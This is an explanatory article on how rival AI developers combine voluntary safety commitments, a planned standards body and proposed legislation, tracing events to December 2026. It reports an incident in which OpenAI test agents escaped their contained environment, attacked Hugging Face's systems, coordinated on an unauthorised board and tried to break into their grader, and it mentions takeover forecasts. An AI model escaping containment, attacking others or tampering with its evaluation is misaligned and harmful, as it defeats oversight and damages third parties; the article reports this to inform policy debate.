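# Safety commitments and joint safety research between rival AI companies

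## The two tracks and the companies on them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These commercial rivals have approached safety along two tracks. The first is formal commitments, which are written promises to take, or refrain from, stated actions for safety. A company may make them alone, with others, by contract or under a statute. The second is joint safety research, in which rivals share findings, money, staff time or access to models. Both tracks go back at least to 2023. They drew wide public debate in the second half of 2026, when the heads of several competing companies called for slower development and three of the companies began to plan a standards body of their own.

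### The companies and what they compete for

Three companies appear in almost every episode. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded, makes Google's Gemini models. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok, also train large models. Nvidia supplies the chips that most of the industry depends on. Any set of rules would also affect other developers, including Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France and Moonshot in China.

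These companies are first of all competitors for customers and capital. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) described a race for market share and investors' cash, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning it while its chief executive was asking for a slower pace. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that before the listing, the company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. OpenAI put off its own listing while it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

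AI companies also compete for scarce staff, and this competition can favour caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recounts asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over. Those companies, he writes, then became much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top". The evidence for this effect is his own testimony, and he concedes that although the leading company has the most influence over the others, it also speeds up the field by staying in the lead. Even a company that wants everyone to go slower therefore has a reason to be first. National rivalry strengthens that reason, since the White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China.

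### Commitments, by who can enforce them

A commitment is binding when someone other than the promiser can penalize the promiser for breaking it. By that measure, a company's own policy is the least binding kind of commitment. It is usually a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. The company writes the framework, interprets it and may rewrite it. This category also includes single decisions, such as Anthropic's decision, announced on 30 November 2026, to delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Staff may resign over a broken policy and customers may leave, but neither can force the company to follow it.

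Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators is also the company's own policy. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) names METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a candidate. Such an assessor makes a breach much easier to detect but does not give anyone the power to punish it.

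Companies have also made joint public pledges. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they later agreed to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards and a first compliance review by a board committee by 31 January 2027. These dates help outsiders see whether a company has done what it promised, but the accord is voluntary. The Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026 is also voluntary. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, agreed in it to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris call. According to BetaKit's *Government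 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

A contract gives the other party a claim in court, so its usefulness for safety depends on who that party is. An auditor hired by a developer under the accord can sue for unpaid fees, but a rival or a member of the public would ordinarily have no claim under that contract if the developer released a model too early. Developers could also contract with one another and set damages in advance, though antitrust law would apply to that agreement.

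A self-regulatory body is founded or funded by the firms it oversees, sets rules for them, and may inspect or punish them. Most proposals cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as the model. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes FINRA as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Expulsion from such a body hurts a firm if it cannot do business without being a member, but if membership is optional, a firm that dislikes a ruling can leave.

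A statute is the strongest form, because a state can fine a company or stop a release whether or not the company agreed to the rule. Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate duties for frontier developers, with a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". There was no draft bill, starting date or threshold for deciding which companies the duties would cover, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The heads of the American companies disagree about how much of this power they want the government to have over them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei favours a federal agency, patterned on the aviation regulator, that could block model releases from the agency's first day, while Hassabis prefers the industry-funded body under federal oversight.

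### Joint research, by how much it exposes

A company reveals the least through published papers, since it chooses what goes into them. Competitors can still gain a good deal from them. Anthropic was founded partly on the argument that other developers could adopt its safety techniques once it had published them.

Sharing a warning exposes more, because a developer that tells its rivals about a new attack, or about a model that misbehaved in testing, often has to admit a weakness of its own. Companies that pool funding for outside research or a common testing facility have to agree on priorities, and in doing so each shows the others which problems it has not solved.

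In a cross-evaluation, one developer runs its safety tests on a rival's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's in 2025. This opens the product to inspection by the firm best placed to profit from its faults. Common test standards can reveal the most about a company, because every participant has to measure itself on the same scale and keep reporting the result. When OpenAI published a record of its models' progress on one such measure in November 2026, its *People must remain in control of the future* described the figures as competitively sensitive.

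This order is approximate. A frank account of a serious accident may reveal more than a joint fund would, and two companies can agree on a test without sharing their scores.

### How the tracks help each other and how they collide

Most safety promises have the form "if a model can do X, the company will first do Y". Somebody has to be able to measure X and to check Y, and research supplies both tests. OpenAI's November proposal illustrates the dependence. It calls for capability thresholds that no developer should pass without showing that its safeguards are sufficient, and it suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for setting them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens (the words or fragments of words that a model processes one at a time), it is

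perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower figure is better. Two companies' figures are comparable only if both use the same passages and allow for the different ways in which their models divide text into tokens. They would also need a test of whether humans can reliably monitor a model, which is OpenAI's suggested condition for passing the first threshold. Without that shared technical work, the companies could all sign the promise and each mean something different by it.

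Commitments can in turn help research. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have been of little use because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries safety researchers. He argues that an extra year or two now would give those researchers time to study models that do show it.

The two tracks conflict because research requires disclosure, while many commitments require restraint. A developer that does both at once tells its rivals how far it has got and gives them time to catch up. OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards.

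Rivals can also abuse either track. They can use meetings about shared tests to learn one another's release plans. A joint promise to hold back can protect their market positions, and a safety standard can be costly enough to keep small competitors out. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has an interest in making this charge because his company would be among those shut out, but the question he raises about who writes the rules matters regardless of his motives.

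The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, belongs to both tracks. It would do the kind of joint research that exposes developers most, by developing test protocols, running large-scale assessments with government laboratories and replacing tests that had become too easy. The commitment would at first be voluntary, with developers submitting models up to 30 days before release. Later it would be close to a statute, because a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if it judged one necessary.

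A pacing agreement, by contrast, is purely a commitment among developers to slow or delay the training or release of more capable models. Amodei distinguishes pacing from a halt because training would continue, with time set aside for safeguards and outside checks. The law firm Holland & Knight says such an agreement might include checkpoints that a model must clear before further development, or limits on computing power or on the use of AI to improve AI. Researchers may design the checkpoints, but the parties are promising one another to produce less, or later. Holland & Knight expects a court to view a joint promise to slow down very differently from a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. For this reason, Amodei raises the possibility of an antitrust waiver, a government assurance or statutory exemption that lets competitors coordinate on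 stated matters without liability under competition law.

### From the 2023 pledges to December 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary safety pledges at the White House. Within days four of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety research and shared practices, so the two tracks began almost together. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal also modeled on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

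The event that set off the autumn's proposals also happened that July. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. By Holland & Knight's account, about 1,200 agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them; some 95 per cent ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system that was grading them. OpenAI then paused part of its training and its work on its next model, Astra. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for pacing; the other was the growing use of AI to build better AI. He feared that within 6 to 12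 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, though he offers no calculation for this forecast. He had better grounds for observing that milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, which made it harder to treat the matter as one company's failure.

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call for a slower pace, and Altman said that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The White House accord followed on 29 September.

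The Australian announcement and the Paris call both came in November. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November, the same day Amodei outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes one version of that limit, in which a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next. Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier that month. The accord's signatories met officials on 3 December to discuss their deadlines. The next day, executives from six companies attended the launch of King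 Charles III's Dumfries House Principles for AI. These guidelines are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### Three views and five disputed questions

People hold three broad views on how the two tracks affect each other. The first is that commitments and joint research strengthen each other, and that the companies should build up both. The second is that only law can bind rivals, whatever they promise or study together. The third is that rivals may share safety research but should not agree to slow down.

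The views differ on five questions. Have companies kept their safety commitments when competitive pressure made them harder to keep? Has joint research survived the same pressure? Does a developer have reason to keep a safety agreement that its rivals might break? How much does antitrust law allow rivals to agree on? How well have self-policing and shared research worked in other industries?

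## The view that commitments and joint research strengthen each other

On this view, companies that want to rely on each other's safety promises should first build tests that show whether each company has kept them. Hassabis made the fullest public case for this view in his July 2026 proposal for a standards body. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since planned their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

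### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis's argument starts from his concern about a "race to the bottom" among the leading developers, which he had already raised in June 2026 in a conversation at Stanford (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). In his essay a month later, he wrote that the technology was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He thinks researchers can solve the technical problems only if developers give themselves enough time, and he does not believe they are doing so.

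The companies also had a more practical reason to want a standards body. In June the American government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". If a standing body set tests that were known in advance, developers could plan releases around them, which gives even a company with little interest in safety some reason to join.

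Under the proposal, the body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and a threshold score. Any model that scored above the threshold would count as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer let others download it. Models from start-ups and universities that fell below the threshold would be exempt. The body would test frontier models for dangerous skill in hacking and biology, and AI agents for signs of deception and attempts to get around their safety controls. It would encourage developers to publish technical details of their models, protect their internal systems, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Industry would provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive specialists and computing power.

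Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival developers before he published. He told Axios that the other leaders agreed with him "at a high level". Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, among those who endorsed the idea, along with the heads of the software companies Block and Box. These endorsements do not oblige anyone to submit a model. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. He has said he will give more time to policy, according to The National, but he no longer runs the work that the body would inspect.

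### The argument, step by step

The argument begins with how vague existing promises are. Suppose that two companies each promise to test their models "thoroughly" for hacking ability before release. One spends a month testing with outside specialists, and the other runs an automated quiz over a weekend. Both can claim to have kept the promise, and no outsider can prove otherwise. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes that frontier developers today largely set their own rules for managing the most serious risks.

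Lehane also gives an example of a promise precise enough to check. OpenAI wants the law to require a developer to notify an organisation promptly, in writing, if a model under development or evaluation breaches the organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. The word "materially" is open to dispute, but an outsider who knows that a break-in occurred can find out whether the developer sent the notice.

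Most promises about models have to be checked with a test rather than a notice, and joint research can help produce those tests. A company that wrote a test alone would know mainly how its own models fail, and its rivals would suspect it of choosing questions that suited those models. Hassabis therefore proposes that developers help write the first tests. But a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it any safer, which researchers call overfitting. To address this, he proposes that the body build up its own technical staff to write "held-out" tests, which developers do not see beforehand. The body would also revise its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first.

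The commitments would help the research in return. A developer that promises to hand over a model up to 30 days before release gives outside researchers access they could not otherwise count on. A promise to report accidents gives them real failures to study. For example, if OpenAI describes how its agents escaped from a closed environment, Anthropic and Google can build a test for the same behaviour in their own models. This mutual benefit is the main reason for putting the commitments and the research in one institution.

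Common tests then make breaches visible. If every developer has to submit a model by a set date, the others can find out who did not. Auditors would check what model tests cannot reveal, such as whether a company vets its staff or monitors the models it uses internally. How much rivals learn would depend on what the body discloses, and Hassabis does not say whether it would publish its results. If the scores stayed confidential, each developer would have to trust the body's staff to tell it when a competitor had failed.

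The last step in the argument is that companies are less afraid of being undercut when they can see their rivals complying. A developer that holds back a finished model for a month risks losing customers to a rival that does not. If it can see the rival waiting too, much of that risk disappears. The same reasoning could extend to larger sacrifices, such as the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis would keep as an option in case AI's risks became serious enough.

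This step is the weakest. Evidence that others are complying reassures a company that is willing to comply as long as they do, but it does not restrain one that would profit from breaking the rule openly, perhaps because it has a much stronger model ready to sell. Visibility could even speed up a collapse, since the other companies would learn of the breach at once and might stop complying too. For the argument to hold, customers, investors, a government or the body itself must penalize exposed breaches heavily enough to deter them.

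### The three companies' talks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI traces the idea to Hassabis's proposal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* cites a spokesperson as saying discussions had been under way since July.

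Lehane gave a slightly different account at a briefing in Washington the same day. He said that OpenAI had been talking with the other two for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited the airline industry as one where competitors had long helped each other on safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to requests for comment. The public account of the talks therefore comes largely from OpenAI and unnamed people, and it includes little about what each company offered or refused. The companies appear to have discussed safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

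OpenAI presents the talks as part of a larger programme. In his essay of 9 September, three days before Amodei's, Lehane calls for mandatory national regulation, more state laws and compatible international standards. OpenAI would also work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Lehane says these would complement, not replace, federal law and democratic oversight. He would start by having developers monitor for models that pursue a goal in ways that violate human intent or established limits. OpenAI is also drawing up its own framework for reporting such incidents, which it hopes will inform federal rules.

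Hassabis and Lehane both want the rules to become compulsory, so it would be unfair to judge their case as if they saw voluntary cooperation as the final arrangement. Hassabis first wants evidence that the tests work, reasoning that a legal duty to pass a bad test would do little good. Lehane wants Congress to act at once while the companies build what they can.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

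The Information reported on 24 September that the three companies' plan had advanced to the choice of a name and possible leaders. Its sources were again unnamed, and the companies did not immediately respond when Stocktwits, whose account appears as Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, asked about it. By that account SAFA would have four tasks:

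- supporting outside organisations that test models before release;
- setting guidelines for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- setting the qualifications that independent auditors of models and developers must have;
- defining what the companies' earlier voluntary pledges require in practice.

The last task most directly addresses the complaint that promises are too vague. For example, SAFA could specify what the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul must contain, and what evidence shows that a model has reached one of a framework's danger levels. An auditor could then compare a company's conduct with a definition that the company did not write alone.

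The working group has not settled whether SAFA should also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run additional evaluations. The choice matters for joint research because SAFA would need its own scientists and computing power to run tests, which would make it close to a shared laboratory. If it only set standards, the research would stay with the companies, CAISI and outside testers.

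The group considered making Sriram Krishnan or Arati Prabhakar chief executive. Krishnan advised the Trump administration on AI, and Prabhakar directed the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and the researcher Paul Christiano. The Chinese journalist 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the group had not yet approached some of these people, and that some may no longer have been under consideration.

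The founders seem to want people whom both American parties and safety researchers would trust. The list also shows how few experts have no ties to the companies. Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and also advises CAISI. Barnes would advise a body that decides who qualifies as an auditor, while her organization, METR, is a candidate to evaluate developers from the inside. Neither connection proves bias, but SAFA would need rules on when an adviser must stand aside.

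The most serious gap concerns penalties. The reports describe what SAFA would define and certify, but Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. SAFA might expel a member, withdraw an auditor's certificate or publish a finding. No report mentions a power to fine a developer or delay a release. In the later stage of Hassabis's design, a model that failed would lose access to the American market. That is a strong penalty, but only the government can impose it, and SAFA as planned would operate without government oversight.

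### Why the federal plan stalled

The companies had wanted a federal overseer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal that the White House was reviewing in July, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Officials drafted an executive order, but Stan reports that it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 puts more weight on industry opposition, since the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, both objected in public.

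The explanations fit together, because the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus within the industry before the government got involved. The three could not show that consensus because Meta and Nvidia were opposed. They decided to go ahead independently, although some of their representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later. Congress offered no quick alternative in an election season. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that members of Congress had before them by 4 December, which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

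SAFA does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. Neither the three companies nor any major news organisation had confirmed a launch, and the reported target of late 2026 or early 2027 had not yet passed. Hassabis had hoped his version would be operating before the end of the year.

Even a short delay would cause a practical problem. Unless SAFA opens and settles its qualifications for auditors before the White House accord's deadline of 31 December, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will choose their auditors before SAFA can certify any. SAFA would then have to approve auditors its own founders already employed, or ask the founders to replace them.

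### Whether the founders would weaken it

Critics doubt that companies will pay for an inspector that causes them serious trouble. The founders could influence the choice of chief executive, the budget, the difficulty of the tests and the definition of a frontier model. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. 李 cites a person who had been involved in the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing safety group. This person thinks companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to answer public worry without solving the underlying problem.

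Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects nearly the opposite, that AI companies asking for permission to coordinate want barriers against new competitors. He called this "moat digging". A body could be both lenient towards its founders and harsh towards everyone else just by choosing tests that the founders already pass and that a smaller company would find expensive to prepare for.

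Hassabis answers the charge of leniency by pointing to the body's design. He told Axios that independent members, such as winners of computing's Turing Award, should hold a majority on the board. In his essay, he says only that the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Held-out tests would limit what the founders could learn in advance, and federal officials would oversee the arrangement. Smaller companies would be exempt while they remained below the frontier, but a start-up that caught up would face the full cost of testing just as it became a serious competitor.

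Supporters can also argue that if CAISI cannot afford to test the strongest models properly, refusing the industry's money would leave those models less tested. The founders are also rivals, so each has a reason to object if the body excuses another. This helps when one founder wants special treatment, but not when all three want the same weaker rule, such as a shorter review before release. In that case, only an outsider with authority would resist.

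These replies defend Hassabis's proposal better than they defend SAFA. The proposal combines industry money with an independent majority and a federal supervisor. SAFA would begin without the supervisor, and it is not clear that its founders have accepted an independent majority. Until they do, the charge that they could weaken SAFA remains largely unanswered.

### Whether Meta and open-model developers would stay outside

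A standard that some strong competitors ignore may not reduce anyone's fear of being undercut. 李 reports that the planners do not expect Meta and many developers of open models to come under SAFA's first round of assessments, partly because the meaning of "frontier model" remains unclear. The standards could apply to them later if their models reached SAFA's thresholds. The founders had not decided how membership would work.

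Open models make the gap more serious. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run or alter a copy. A company that controls access to its model can add safeguards after release, but an open developer cannot reliably add them to copies that other people hold. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open developers, who are also the least likely to be covered. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. If he is right, those dangers could remain even if every SAFA member fully complied.

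Lehane partly answers this in his essay, where he writes that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier. If the outsiders are several months behind, a 30-day review barely weakens a member's competitive position, and members mainly fear one another. This answer weakens with time, because Lehane also expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. It also addresses only competition, and a model that trails the leaders commercially can still be capable of serious harm.

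Hassabis expects outsiders to join for the prestige, because being tested would mark a developer as one of the leaders. Prestige may attract a young company that needs investors and customers, but it gives Meta little reason to join, since Meta is already famous and its chief executive opposed the federal version of the plan.

The White House accord offers a more promising route. Meta signed it and agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. If SAFA's qualifications for auditors became the accepted ones, Meta might hire an auditor who met them without joining SAFA. SAFA could influence Meta's practice this way, but it could not make Meta submit a model, and the accord does not cover the many open-model developers who never signed it. Hassabis relies on the later, compulsory stage of his plan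 to reach those developers. That stage needs the government, whose support the three companies failed to secure, and it would not stop people outside the United States from running a model whose weights were already public.

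## The view that only law can bind rivals

SAFA's founders cannot make Meta join, and nothing in their reported plan would stop one of the three from leaving. Supporters of the second view argue that every voluntary scheme has these weaknesses, so the rules have to cover all frontier developers whether they agree or not. Amodei is the best-known advocate of this view, and the rules would bind his own company.

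### Why restraint costs the careful company

If a developer finishes a model in March and holds it until June for more safety work, while its rivals release theirs at once, the developer loses three months of sales. It may also fall behind in research, because its rivals can use their new models to help build better ones while it waits. The public gains little from the delay, since models with the same dangerous abilities have been on sale since March. If a law makes every developer wait until June, the careful developer still loses those sales, but no rival can use the three months to overtake it.

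In his November essay, Amodei also argues that voluntary commitments can't protect the public, because even if most developers behaved perfectly, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to put people at risk (quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). As a rough calculation, if each of the six companies that signed the White House accord independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all six would keep it is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. Companies also watch one another, so one breach would tempt the rest. A law with a serious penalty should raise every company's chance of complying, though not to 100 per cent.

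Anthropic's own plans fit the argument. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next, but Anthropic plans to try only 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Amodei still maintains that the "race to the top" is a powerful force against the commercial pressure to cut corners. This is in tension with his case for legislation, because the stronger that force is, the less a statute is needed. He resolves the tension by treating voluntary action as useful but incomplete. It can show that a practice works and lead some rivals to adopt it, and the law then has to deal with those who refuse.

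### What Amodei asks Congress to require

Amodei called for binding rules before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that laws requiring only disclosure were no longer enough and that the government should regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft.

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hindered agreement. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei asked governments to impose the first step on Anthropic's rivals, but the second still depended largely on cooperation between companies.

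By November he had put the domestic parts of the plan into an outline for legislation. It has five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or put one to use internally. They would publicly disclose serious incidents and share the most sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, hacking and loss of human control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
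3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, who could come from the government or from licensed private bodies.
4. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds, attach safety and security requirements to each, and block models that passed a threshold without meeting them.

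The fourth principle is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a developer needed six months to get from one generation of models to the next, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about nine months, and three years would bring four generations instead of six. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. Developers might also avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count as "significantly more capable". The regulator would need a good measure of capability to prevent this. Amodei would also let the regulator lengthen the wait substantially.

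The fifth principle gives the government more power than the second, which would require officials to find that a particular model posed an unacceptable risk. Under the fifth, they could stop a model if its abilities had outpaced its safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed account of the plan, Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and names CAISI as the agency. A cap would be easier to check, but it would miss models that improved through better methods.

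Officials could abuse such powers, and Anthropic has reason to take that risk seriously after the June freeze of its models. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process so that officials cannot block models arbitrarily or in secret.

### What Altman and Brockman propose instead

A few hours after Amodei published his principles, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They start from the same problem as Amodei, that caution can become a competitive disadvantage, and say OpenAI wants shared standards to prevent this.

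They propose two principles. The first would limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. They argue that even an AI that shared its makers' goals might be impossible to control if nobody could understand it. The limit could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. The second principle ties capability thresholds to proven safeguards and closely resembles Amodei's fifth. Deutscher (2026) compares the two in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

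Amodei would give the decision to an agency with power to block the model. Altman and Brockman write that society must determine how far superintelligence should go, but they name no regulator and no one to check compliance. They also leave open where the first limit should lie, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. The only consequence their essay offers for a developer that passes a threshold without the safeguards is the disapproval of that developer's rivals.

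OpenAI's most senior leaders left legislation out of the essay in which they set limits on their own product, and a reader could take their proposal as an agreement among developers. The omission does not show that OpenAI opposes legislation, since Lehane had called for mandatory national regulation in September.

The measure they favour, perplexity, would also be hard to write into law as it stands. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A regulator would need access to each model to produce its own. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale.

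### Critics outside the companies

Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped write the voluntary pledge that companies made at the White House in 2023. He says the people who wrote it recognised even then that pledges would not be enough, which is why President Biden followed it with an executive order. President Trump later overrode that order. Sanger (2026) reports in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that Buchanan thinks the case for federal action is now even clearer. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic and other AI companies, so he is not entirely independent, but he is also being candid about the limits of his own work.

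Sanger compares AI with other dangerous products. Drug companies cannot approve their own medicines and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft, yet OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models it will help create. After the White House accord, Trump said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other." National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

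Other critics want legislation partly because they distrust Amodei as well as his rivals. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but thinks the public should stop entrusting him with so much power. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory rules but doubts that the proposed tests and audits would have enough force. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. These critics all reject self-regulation, but they disagree about whether the law should monitor the race to build more powerful AI, slow it or end it.

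Some people outside the industry prefer the voluntary route. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

### How California makes a company keep its own promise

American law already gives voluntary promises a little force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a developer that advertised a safety policy and ignored it could face a case. The Commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers on a point that mattered to them. A company can reduce this risk by promising less or by using vaguer terms.

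California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deals with that problem by making the promise compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

A large developer must first write and publish a safety framework. The statute lets the company choose its safeguards but lists the subjects the framework must address. These include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the company's measures to reduce that risk, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than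 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

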